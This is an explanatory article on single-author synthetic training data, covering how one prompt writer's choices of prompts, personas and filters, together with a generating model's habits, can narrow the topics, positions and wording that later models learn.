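# Single-author synthetic data and the narrowing of a model's perspective

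## What single-author synthetic data is

Single-author synthetic data is machine-generated training data for which one person chose most of the topics, prompts and stances, as well as the filters that determine which examples are kept. A language model writes the examples, often tens of thousands of them, and developers use them to adjust other language models. Those models then learn from text whose subject matter and opinions may depend heavily on one person's judgement.

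The worry is about the next model's *perspective*, the distribution of positions it takes on questions where informed people disagree. When many users ask whether rent control helps tenants, one model might give several defensible answers and another might give the same answer nearly every time. Experiments have mostly varied the model that writes the data, the data's slant (a consistent lean towards one position) or the rule for selecting examples. Few if any have varied the number of human authors, so claims about its effect rest largely on inference.

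### Models, prompts and sampling

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text before it. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. Pretraining a large commercial model may take months, whereas fine-tuning typically takes minutes to hours, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). A prompt is the text a person gives a model to get a response. A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the prompt and sets, for example, a role or a tone.

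Yan's *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning* defines synthetic data as data from a model or a simulated environment rather than from human annotators or the ordinary web. The *generating model* writes the examples, and the *trained model* learns from them. In distillation, the trained model learns skills from a stronger generating model. In self-improvement, a model trains on its own output, which over many rounds can degrade it, an effect researchers call model collapse. The *prompt writer* is always the human who writes the instructions, templates and acceptance rules.

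Temperature is a setting that controls how random the generating model's output is. The model computes a score s for every possible next token, and the software picks a token with probability proportional to exp(s/τ), where τ is the temperature. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the top token has a 67 per cent chance of being picked and the bottom one 9 per cent. At a temperature of 2, those chances become 51 and 19 per cent, and at zero the software always picks the top token. Raising the temperature therefore makes unlikely continuations more common, but it also makes the output somewhat less correct. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, add that temperature is linked to variety only among repeated samples from the same context. To vary a whole dataset, they changed the number of seed topics instead.

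Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text. For a text of N tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens) )

where P(xᵢ | earlier tokens) is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had 20 equally likely tokens to choose from. Developers also use perplexity as a filter: they discard text that a reference model predicts badly, on the assumption that it is incoherent or off the subject. An unusual but sound argument can score badly too.

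### How one person makes a dataset

The prompt writer starts with a list of topics. For a small model that answers questions about economics, the list might include inflation and trade policy. The writer then drafts templates, which are sentences with a gap for the topic, such as "Explain the effects of [topic] to a first-year student". The writer may also add a system prompt and a few sample answers, known as seed examples, for the generating model to imitate. Software fills the gaps and sends each prompt to the generating model, often many times.

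The writer also has to define a good answer. The definition can be as crude as a length limit and a list of banned words, or as detailed as a rubric that another model applies to every output. The trained model learns only from the answers that pass.

Practitioners described much the same procedure to Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*. Between May and August 2024, the researchers interviewed 19 people who build generative AI and 10 experts in responsible AI, from 14 organisations in the United States. Among those who wanted tight control, the most common method was to have a model produce variations on hand-picked seed examples. Others designed templates that steered the output towards particular topics or demographic groups. Some allowed more freedom, for instance by having the model write as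 an imagined person, and rewrote the prompt whenever the results did not match their expectations. This rewriting is a form of selection, because the writer drops prompts whose results look wrong before any formal filter runs.

The practitioners did most of their checking by what they called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". One of them wanted test material that reflected a range of social identities and found that every response was about tacos, because a single seed example that mentioned Mexican food had got into the prompts and overridden the other instructions. That fault was absurd enough to notice, but a seed example with a mild political lean would be much harder to spot by scrolling through the output.

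### The dataset as a formula

The whole procedure fits into one line:

p(x) ∝ a(x) · Σ_z w(z) · G(x | z)

- x is one complete training example, such as a question with its answer, and p(x) is its share of the finished dataset.
- z is a full prompt, including the system prompt, the topic and any seed examples. The sign Σ_z means a sum over all the prompts in use.
- w(z) is the share of all requests that use prompt z. These shares add up to 1.
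- G(x | z) is the probability that the generating model, at the chosen temperature, produces x from prompt z.
- a(x) is the probability that x passes the acceptance rule, from 0 (always discarded) to 1 (always kept).
- ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its total over all possible examples makes the shares add up to 1.

In single-author data, one person controls both w and a. For example, answers about the minimum wage might conclude either that it reduces employment or that moderate increases do little harm. A neutral prompt leads the generating model to the job-loss conclusion 40 per cent of the time, while "Explain how minimum wages reduce employment" does so 90 per cent of the time. If the writer uses this loaded prompt three times as often as the neutral one, the job-loss share of the raw output is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 77.5 per cent. If the acceptance rule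 then keeps 80 per cent of the job-loss answers and 40 per cent of the others, perhaps because the rubric rewards firm statements about job losses, their share of the finished dataset rises to 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.09), or about 87 per cent. These numbers are invented, but in general the effects of a lean in the prompts and a lean in the filter multiply.

The writer can choose a different generating model G or change its temperature, but each model has tendencies that no one on the project selected. In the study by Kapania and colleagues, one practitioner asked a model for synonyms of words in a list of test prompts and, for "red", got associations with blood as well as other colours. Another found that a model with safety training would not play a user asking for stereotypes, which disrupted a safety test. If no prompt in use can draw a certain answer x from the model, then G(x | z) is zero in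 every term of the sum and x never appears in the data, because the acceptance rule can only remove answers, not add them.

### Coverage, position and wording

Narrowing is a loss of range in topics, opinions or language. One person might build a fine-tuning set of 10,000 answers about economics from 200 prompts, with 50 accepted answers to each.

*Coverage* narrows when the prompts leave out relevant questions. The 200 prompts cover inflation, taxation, trade and wages, but not unpaid care work or the debts of poor countries. Fifty more answers per prompt would double the dataset but fill neither gap, unless the new answers happened to cover those topics.

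*Position* narrows when a topic is present but the answers about it agree too much. If 500 of the 10,000 answers concern the minimum wage and, as in the calculation above, about 435 of them conclude that it reduces employment, checking the list of topics would not reveal the problem.

*Wording* narrows when the answers sound alike. For example, nearly all 10,000 might open with a definition, continue with a short list and close with a note of caution. This can happen even when the answers include both sides of the minimum-wage dispute.

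Any one of these can occur without the others. The 435 job-loss answers might have almost no phrases in common, and a dataset with a uniform style might cover every topic in a textbook. They also tend to have different causes. Coverage depends mostly on w, the choice of prompts. The prompts, the generating model or the acceptance rule can shift position. Wording often comes from the generating model's habits, though a single template can also impose it. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) includes a template for rewriting documents of any kind in "high quality English language as in texts on Wikipedia", which keeps their subjects varied but makes their prose converge on one register.

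### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

The best-documented early case of a large dataset with few human authors is *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, December 2022). The researchers and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one worked instance. OpenAI's GPT-3 used these to generate 52,445 instructions, about 300 per seed, and 82,439 instances, at a cost of around $600. The seeds came from a small group rather than a single author, but the case shows that a few people's choices can be the basis for a large dataset.

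Each request for new instructions included eight existing ones, six written by humans and two generated earlier by the model, so the model supplied part of w in the formula. The temperature was 0.7 for instructions and zero for instances. A new instruction joined the pool only if its overlap with every instruction already there was below 0.7 on ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for words shared in the same order. The researchers also excluded instructions with words such as "image" or "graph", which suggest tasks a text model cannot do. These rules remove near-copies and impossible tasks but do not balance the opinions in the data.

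The generating model's tendencies showed up quickly. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences without errors. Wang and colleagues responded with a second template for classification tasks, in which the model first names the possible labels and then writes an input for each. This change in w corrected the tendency in G, and it worked because someone had noticed it.

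That second template has its own seed examples. One sorts political opinions by party. Its sample Democrat wants everyone to have access to healthcare regardless of income, and its sample Republican wants people to keep more of their earnings. The examples were fixed, so one author's shorthand for a political divide was in the prompt every time the model wrote instances for one of the 11,584 classification instructions. Whether this affected the data is unknown.

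One of the researchers checked 200 of the synthetic examples and judged only 54 per cent valid in every part. Training on the data still raised GPT-3's score on a standard set of unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, which largely explains why the method spread.

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (March 2023) reused the 175 seeds with a newer OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. They generated 52,000 examples for less than $500 and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on them in three hours for under $100. In a blind comparison, the resulting model, Alpaca, won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times. Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, which Taori and colleagues attributed to the short outputs of text-davinci-003. The trained model had picked up a stylistic trait from the generating model that nobody had asked for.

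The test behind that comparison deserves some caution. Some of the Self-Instruct researchers wrote the set of 252 questions it drew from, and five of Alpaca's student authors judged the answers. If the Self-Instruct group never thought of a subject, it could be missing from both the seeds and the test, and the score would not show the gap.

Unnatural Instructions, a dataset from the same month as Self-Instruct, started with even fewer seeds. According to Yan's survey, it grew from 15 human-written examples to about 68,000. Later projects can also reuse existing templates. *REFINE-AF* (2025) used Alpaca's prompt to generate 15,000 more instructions.

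### How common the practice is

No published count shows how many people write the prompts behind current models. Synthetic data is well established in the stages after pretraining, as *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* notes. Interviews by Kapania and colleagues suggest that picking seeds by hand and relying on personal judgement are ordinary practice, at least among the mostly text-focused American practitioners they reached. The researchers did not ask how many prompt writers each dataset had.

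Company disclosures do not show how many people wrote the prompts used to generate synthetic data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average was just under 41, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. One indicator covers the instructions that developers gave to human data workers, but the corresponding indicators for synthetic data cover only the main sources and their purpose. A company could therefore earn full marks without disclosing how many people wrote its prompts.

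Recent recipes differ widely in how many people contributed to the inputs. *FineInstructions* (2026) draws on about 18 million templates from real users' queries, which makes it nearly the opposite of single-author data in terms of w. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a fully synthetic corpus built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, a small base for a whole model, though a great many volunteers wrote them. The fine-tuning set in *Grove MoE* (2025) started from one to two million seed examples, a mix of human annotations and open-source material. After expanding the set, the developers had a model grade every type of data against a detailed rubric, so even a dataset with very many contributors had to pass a central acceptance rule.

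## How far one prompt writer limits a dataset

No published experiment appears to have directly tested how much a single prompt writer limits a dataset, though one would be easy to design. One person could write the prompts for 10,000 examples and 50 people could write the prompts for another 10,000. The same model would answer both sets, and researchers would compare the topics and positions in the two datasets.

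*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) studies language models that label texts for social scientists, and measures how much the labels change between prompts with the same meaning. A single researcher wrote all of the prompts. The paper lists this as a limitation because other people would use their own vocabulary, and the labels might then vary more. It recommends repeating the study with several researchers. That repeat would still test labelling, in which the model picks from a few fixed answers, rather than the writing of training data.

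Other labelling studies suggest that phrasing can matter a lot. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded one prompt in several ways without changing its meaning. Using synonyms changed the results by about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but rearranging clauses changed them by 8 to 28 points compared with other phrasings. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) compared prompting strategies for socially sensitive labels such as hate speech. A researcher who asked the model to reason step by step would have reported very different results from one who framed the task around safety, though both choices are reasonable.

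The effect also seems to be larger on difficult cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) applied 64 prompts to each text and found that a model's labels generally varied more between prompts when human coders had also disagreed about the text. If generation works the same way, a prompt writer's phrasing would have the most influence on contested questions, which make up a model's perspective. But the study tested labels, not written answers, and a text can be hard to classify without being about a controversy.

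### Crowdworkers and their instructions

Before language models wrote much training data, researchers paid crowdworkers to write it online. A small group often wrote most of a dataset, so these projects are a useful precedent. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined three such datasets in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* OpenBookQA contains science questions by 84 people, five of whom wrote about 53 per cent of it. In CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, five of the 132 writers wrote about 70 per cent. MNLI is far larger, with about 400,000 examples on whether one sentence follows from another, and its five most prolific writers wrote only about 22 per cent.

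The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018. When they included the writer's identity with each example, accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 per cent on OpenBookQA and from 82.9 to 84.5 per cent on MNLI. The 1.7-point rise on CommonsenseQA could easily have been chance. They then tested whether the model could identify the writer from the text alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers, but below 0.5 for the most productive MNLI writers.

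The last experiment is the most relevant to single-author data. Geva and colleagues trained the model on examples from some writers and tested it on examples from others. For OpenBookQA, they held out five groups of five occasional contributors, and accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. Those test sets were small, roughly 45 to 130 questions, and the results varied a lot between runs. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for only about half of the groups.

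To check whether the unfamiliar writers had simply asked harder questions, Geva and colleagues took one prolific writer at a time and moved 10 to 30 per cent of that writer's examples into the training data. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points in both question-answering datasets, so the model had needed to learn how that person wrote, and the questions had not been especially hard. The same change made little difference on MNLI, which they attributed to the dataset's size and its more even spread of contributions.

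A prompt writer is more like the researcher who drafts crowdworkers' instructions than like a crowdworker, because the prompt writer tells a model what to write instead of writing the examples. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied such instructions for 14 language benchmarks, which contained about eight sample items on average. For each benchmark, they searched by hand for the most common word pattern in the samples and then counted it in the data the workers produced. The pattern appeared in 72.7 per cent of the samples and 60.5 per cent of the finished items.

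In one benchmark's section on the duration of events, all three sample questions used the words "how long". So did 87.6 per cent of the questions crowd workers wrote, though they could have asked for "the duration of" something instead. In five of the benchmarks, the dominant pattern was more common in the workers' data than in the instructions. When Parmar and colleagues collected new data for two benchmarks without showing any samples, the dominant patterns became much rarer, which is good evidence that the samples caused the repetition.

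The repetition affected the trained models too. Smaller models trained only on examples with the dominant pattern averaged 55.9 on test items that shared it and 42.2 on items that did not. Larger models averaged 54.5 and 50. Training on the full datasets shrank the gap to 4 points for the smaller models and 1.4 points for the larger ones, so even a minority of differently worded examples helped.

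Many people wrote these benchmarks, yet a few examples from the organisers still determined much of the wording. If one person drafts the instructions, adding more people to write from them may therefore not help. The patterns were phrases such as "how many" and "what is the name", so the study supports a claim about narrow wording and, to some extent, narrow coverage, but it did not measure the opinions expressed.

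Later work suggests that replacing crowdworkers with a model does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that three language models, asked to recreate part of SNLI, an older dataset in the same style as MNLI, took much the same shortcuts as crowdworkers. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that datasets built like Self-Instruct and Alpaca often inherit the limited variety of their seed instructions.

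### How many independent views a dataset contains

Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem. A thousand interviews in one village say less about a country than a thousand interviews spread across it, because neighbours tend to resemble one another. The formula converts such a clustered sample into the number of unrelated interviews that would be equally informative:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

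- n is the total number of examples.
- m is the number of examples per writer.
- r is the correlation between two examples by the same writer. At 0 they are no more alike than examples by different writers, and at 1 they are identical in whatever the researcher is measuring.
- n_eff is the effective sample size.

The formula follows from adding up variances. Suppose each example receives a score for its position on the minimum wage, and the scores have variance σ². The sum of one writer's m scores then has variance mσ² from the individual scores, plus m(m − 1)rσ² from the correlation r between each pair. Summing over all n/m writers and dividing by n² gives the variance of the dataset's average, σ²(1 + (m − 1)r)/n. An average of n_eff unrelated examples would have variance σ²/n_eff. Setting the two variances equal gives the formula.

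In a dataset of 10,000 examples with r = 0.1, a single writer gives m = 10,000 and an effective sample size of 10,000/1,000.9, or about 10 independent views. If 100 writers contribute 100 examples each, the effective sample size is 10,000/10.9, or about 917. More data from the same writer barely helps, because the effective size for one writer can never exceed 1/r, so even 100,000 examples would count as about 10.

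The value of 0.1 is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured r for prompt writers. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough sense of scale. In the study, 12 models listed uses for a plastic bottle in response to ten different prompts, with 100 runs of each combination of model and prompt. The choice of prompt explained 36 per cent of the variance in the ideas' originality, but only 4 per cent of the variance in the number of ideas listed. The table uses both figures alongside the assumed 0.1.

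| Prompt writers | Examples per writer | n_eff if r = 0.04 | n_eff if r = 0.1 | n_eff if r = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 244 | 99 | 28 |
| 100 | 100 | 2,016 | 917 | 273 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 7,353 | 5,263 | 2,358 |

These values of r are only stand-ins, because Haase and colleagues measured differences between prompts, not between people. One team wrote all ten prompts and made some of them different on purpose, for example by adding a creative persona. Their result does show that r depends heavily on the property being measured. A writer might strongly influence the positions in a dataset but have almost no effect on the length of the answers.

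The table also assumes that everyone contributes equally. If they do not, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared contributions divided by n, which gives the busiest writers extra weight. With CommonsenseQA's distribution of work, a dataset of 10,000 examples by 132 people would have an effective size of about 99 at r = 0.1, about the same as if ten people had shared the work equally.

The formula assumes that writers are drawn at random from a population, but prompt writers are not. A hundred colleagues at one company may have similar educations and read the same news, so answers are correlated between writers as well as within each writer's own work. They may also all use the same generating model, which adds the same patterns to everyone's examples. In both cases, 917 is too high. The effective sample size also describes how precisely a dataset reflects the average view of that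 population. Ten independent views in this sense can include the same opinion several times, and a dataset with a large effective size could still omit a minority position.

The formula may be too pessimistic for a single writer, because the writer partly controls r. If a writer requests exactly as many answers for rent control as against it, the balance of positions does not depend on their own opinion, and r for that question is slightly below zero. The value of r for position therefore depends on whether people can get a model to express views they do not hold themselves.

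### Prompting for other people's views

A prompt writer can ask for the opposing case directly. Many go further and use personas, which are short descriptions of people whose viewpoint the generating model should adopt. Persona Hub, a collection generated by a language model, has over a billion of them. In the previous section's formula for a dataset, a large set of personas spreads the prompt shares w(z) over many different prompts, so it looks like a cheap substitute for hiring many writers.

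In *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues (2024) tested the political leanings of these personas. They had four small open models answer the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test while playing each of 200,000 personas from the collection. The test gives scores from −10 to 10 on two axes, one economic and one running from libertarian to authoritarian. The personas' descriptions varied widely, but in all four models most personas landed in the left-libertarian quarter.

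Asking for a position explicitly worked better. Adding "right authoritarian" to the descriptions moved every model a long way, and the average for Llama 3.1 shifted 2.2 points to the right and 3.2 points towards authoritarian answers. Adding "left libertarian" pushed two models further in that direction and had little effect on the economic scores of the other two. It also made some of the simulated crowds more uniform. For Qwen 2.5, the average distance between a persona and the centre of the group fell from 1.56 to 0.83. One person can evidently obtain positions that the model would rarely offer unprompted, but has to know which positions to name, and the label may override other differences between personas. A multiple-choice test also doesn't measure how well the model could argue for a position.

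Most writers will not fill in thousands of biographies by hand, so they leave the details to the model. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of leaving more of the details to it. Their first set of personas used only US census data, such as age, sex, race and state. In the second, a model added facts such as income and occupation from fixed lists. In the third, it also added subjective traits, including political affiliation, and in the fourth it wrote a free-form description. The researchers generated about a million personas with six open models and simulated how the personas would vote.

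Personas built only from census data came closest to the real election results. The simulated voters moved further left with each layer of detail the model added, until every state voted for the Democratic candidate in the simulated 2024 election. The same drift appeared for the 2016 and 2020 elections, whose results were presumably in the models' training data. Personas with more generated detail were also more likely to prefer an environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, and the liberal arts to science and engineering.

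The prompts had asked for "unbiased" and "diverse" personas, and several variants that urged neutrality made no substantial difference. The descriptions offer a partial explanation. They became more positive as the model wrote more of them, often mentioning family, community and pride but rarely hardship. Li and colleagues found that one model, Yi-34B, leaned clearly to the right instead, so the direction depends on the generating model. A prompt writer who uses such personas lets that model determine part of w, so the model's tendencies replace some of the influence of the writer's own opinions.

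Models can also exaggerate the people they imitate. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) found that GPT-4 was highly prone to caricature when it simulated political and marginalised groups. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) compared six models with 1,186 real people who had posted about the 2024 US election on X. The models answered the same posts that these people had answered. Some prompts gave only the person's political leaning, while others gave a nickname, a biography and a sample of earlier posts.

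The longer prompts improved DeepSeek's imitations of Republican users in one sense, raising the share of replies that a classifier judged pro-Republican from about 45 to 95 per cent. But for politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71 to 13 per cent, though the larger Gemini model still wrote a fair number of them. Overall, the models used too many partisan hashtags and emojis and became more hostile than the people they imitated. Nudo and colleagues also found that the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones.

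Caricatured answers can make a training set look balanced when it isn't. A writer who supports a higher minimum wage might prompt a model for 250 answers in favour and 250 against. If the answers against are all shrill or simplistic, the trained model learns a weak version of that side. A writer who disagrees with a view may also be worse at noticing when the generated answers misrepresent it, although none of these studies tested that.

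Several results are more favourable to personas. *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (2024) reports that adding personas to generation prompts made synthetic pretraining data more diverse and improved the models trained on it. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), researchers gave story writers plot ideas from a range of AI personas rather than from one prompt. Ideas from the same persona resembled one another, but the whole pool was varied enough to help preserve the diversity of the finished stories.

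The benefit of personas depends on what a study compares them with. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, compared two sets of persona-based instructions with two sets written by people, and the human sets were more varied on every measure. They then had models answer 100 creative-writing prompts as 100 different personas. Personas made the wording of answers from DeepSeek-V3, a large model, more varied than that of its ordinary answers, and about as varied as that of human answers or more so. The gain was slight for the smaller Llama 3.3 70B. Detailed personas worked no better than short ones, so "a PR manager" did about as well as a full sentence about that manager's expertise. Longer and more detailed instructions also tended to override the persona. Kambhatla and colleagues mainly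 measured vocabulary and repetition, and left largely open how much the texts varied in meaning.

Dong and Yakura (2026) probably make the most demanding comparison, in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*. They asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as a boring class or a messy room. Then they built a persona from each participant's background, including age, education, income, first language and political orientation, and gave the same task to three models. They converted each metaphor into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how close it was to the average of the others.

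Every simulated group was less diverse than every human group. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3 per cent of the diversity of people who worked without AI. Having the personas of non-native speakers write in their first languages helped, but did not close the gap. Raising the temperature also helped, up to a point. At the highest setting, GPT-4o mini's responses became more varied, but about one in seven words was gibberish. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) had already found that using the system prompt to instruct a model to give more imaginative answers only slightly increased the variety of its responses, which remained far less varied than those of humans.

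Findings about short metaphors may not apply to arguments about economic policy, and a future model might do better. For now, a lone prompt writer with a good set of personas seems able to widen a dataset somewhat, but not to reproduce the range of the people described. Background facts may also be the wrong basis for personas. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), Sorensen grouped people by values inferred from their earlier judgements. These groups predicted people's other judgements far better than the same number of demographic groups did. A prompt writer can invent an age and an occupation but needs answers from real people to build these value profiles.

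### Collecting data from many people

Real contributors bring knowledge and concerns that a prompt writer doesn't have to think of first. Their texts also tend to be more varied than synthetic ones. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), human-written data scored 0.971 for diversity of meaning and synthetic data 0.951, and the vocabulary of the human-written data grew much faster as the datasets became larger. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026), Tripto, Zhang and colleagues combined several generating models and gave them themes from real YouTube comments, but the output was still less diverse than the human originals.

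In the metaphor experiment, non-native English speakers working without AI wrote slightly more varied metaphors as a group than native speakers did, with an average similarity of 0.398 against 0.421. When GPT-4o suggested the ideas, average similarity rose to about 0.45 in both groups. The suggestions reduced variety by more than the original difference between the groups.

Using the model later in the process did much less harm. Some participants thought of their own metaphor and used GPT-4o only to help explain it, and their metaphors stayed nearly as varied as those of people who had no help. Their explanations did start to sound alike, so the AI's help narrowed the wording more than the ideas. This suggests a compromise for synthetic data in which many people supply the topics and arguments and a model writes them up. Dong and Yakura did not train any model on the results, so it is unknown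 whether the benefit would carry over to a trained model.

The *Aya Dataset* (2024) project gathered instructions in many languages over a year. Contributors joined and left throughout, and the average participant was active for about five days. Most were busiest just after joining, while a small group stayed active for long periods. A dataset like this can have many contributors and still depend on a few of them, as CommonsenseQA did. The organisers also found it particularly hard to keep quality consistent among so many people.

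Shared instructions can undo some of the gain, as happened with the "how long" questions. Parmar and colleagues therefore recommend that organisers collect a growing pool of varied examples and show each worker a different random selection. The same approach could work for prompt writers, who might otherwise all copy the style of the first few templates. The data can also narrow again if one person decides which contributions to keep.

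### The case for a single author

Using a single author has advantages, and for many purposes the loss of range hardly matters. A company that wants a model to turn invoices into a standard format doesn't need examples from a hundred authors. A consistent voice is useful even on contested subjects. If 100 authors have different ideas about how long an answer should be or when to express doubt, the trained model may handle both inconsistently, depending on small details of the question. Despite its title, *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) acknowledges earlier research on the importance of a consistent format.

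The best-known support for small, careful datasets is LIMA (2023), in which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 selected examples. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* cites it as evidence that quality matters more than quantity, and the *Aya Dataset* paper draws a similar lesson. One person could read 1,000 examples closely in a few weeks, but not the 52,000 in Alpaca. However, LIMA tested careful selection and did not test whether the number of people selecting makes a difference. A model can also give excellent answers to ordinary requests and still take the same side whenever someone asks about rent control.

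Having a single prompt writer also makes responsibility clearer, because a developer who finds a fault knows whom to ask and which file to correct. The source of a problem can be harder to find in crowdsourced data. Researchers had often blamed biases in such datasets on the workers' writing habits before Parmar and colleagues traced many of the patterns to the instructions. Geva and colleagues could study the influence of individual writers only in datasets that recorded who wrote each example.

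The strongest argument for a single author is probably that one person's bias is easier to disclose. A developer can publish every prompt with a note that the author is, say, an economist who favours free trade, and users can take that into account. A dataset by 100 anonymous colleagues may lean just as far while looking like a consensus. *Two Wrongs, No Right* similarly recommends that social scientists report both the prompt and the model and, where possible, compare at least two combinations of them before drawing conclusions.

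A note disclosing a prompt writer's biases covers only the ones the writer knows about. An economist can declare a belief in free trade but would not think to mention that the prompts include no questions about unpaid care work. Publishing the full list of prompts would help, because someone with different interests could read it and find the gap.

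## How the generating model reduces diversity

A published list of prompts shows what the writer asked for, but not how varied the answers were. When a writer requests 50 answers to the same prompt, all the variation must come from the generating model, and many models strongly favour a few answers. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80 per cent of the time when asked for a random weekday, and that four cities make up 75 per cent of Gemma-3's answers to a request for a city. Two requests to Qwen3 for a weekday would therefore return the same day at least 64 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if it chose evenly among the five weekdays.

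Raising the temperature may not help much. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to follow requests. On prompts that called for an even choice between options, the models gave the same option in more than 94 per cent of calls. For some prompts, the gap in scores between options was over 14. At a temperature τ, a gap of 14 makes the higher-scoring option exp(14/τ) times as likely as the other, which is about 1.2 million times at a temperature of 1 and 1,100 times at 2.

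### Repetition within and between models

Models also repeat themselves when answering ordinary requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, 50 times per request, at a temperature of 1. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where identical answers score 1 and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Min-p, a sampling method designed to increase variety, reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61.2 per cent of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8.

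Different models also gave similar answers. Average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about wealth and success. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the companies may share data sources or train on one another's synthetic text, but they did not test either explanation.

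These scores overstate the repetition. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed many of the original answers and found that two answers to the same prompt typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas are clearly different, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs exceed 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction.

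Counting ideas directly also shows strong concentration. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and people have made that comparison since antiquity. Neither team had a matched set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small sample online but suspected that language models had written most of it.

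The most effective rewordings of the prompt, including one that told the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, reduced the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase. Rewording a prompt can therefore make a favourite answer less dominant, but may not produce many new ideas.

### Why training makes answers more alike

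A base model is a language model that has only gone through pretraining. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually fine-tune it on sample answers and then use preference training, in which people rate or compare answers and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind that people prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this second stage narrows the model's output because people like familiar text. They express the reward that an answer earns as

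reward(x) = quality(x) + α · log B(x | z)

- x is an answer and z is the prompt.
- B(x | z) is the probability that the base model gives answer x to that prompt. It serves as a measure of how typical the answer is.
- α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text.

To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset of human ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, so correctness could not explain why raters preferred one over the other. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model as the measure of typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. Raters therefore tended to find the more predictable of two equally correct answers more helpful.

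Preference training looks for the probabilities P(x | z) that give the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best solution is proportional to B(x | z) · exp(reward(x)/β). Substituting the expression for the reward gives

P(x | z) ∝ B(x | z)^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality(x)/β)

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power of B matters. As an invented example, suppose a base model gives three equally good answers about rent control 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time. If β is half of α, the exponent is 3, and the shares after training become about 78, 17 and 5 per cent. This can happen even if the raters don't agree with the first answer, as long as its text is more familiar. The researchers tested the theory mostly on creative writing and factual questions, not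 on political positions.

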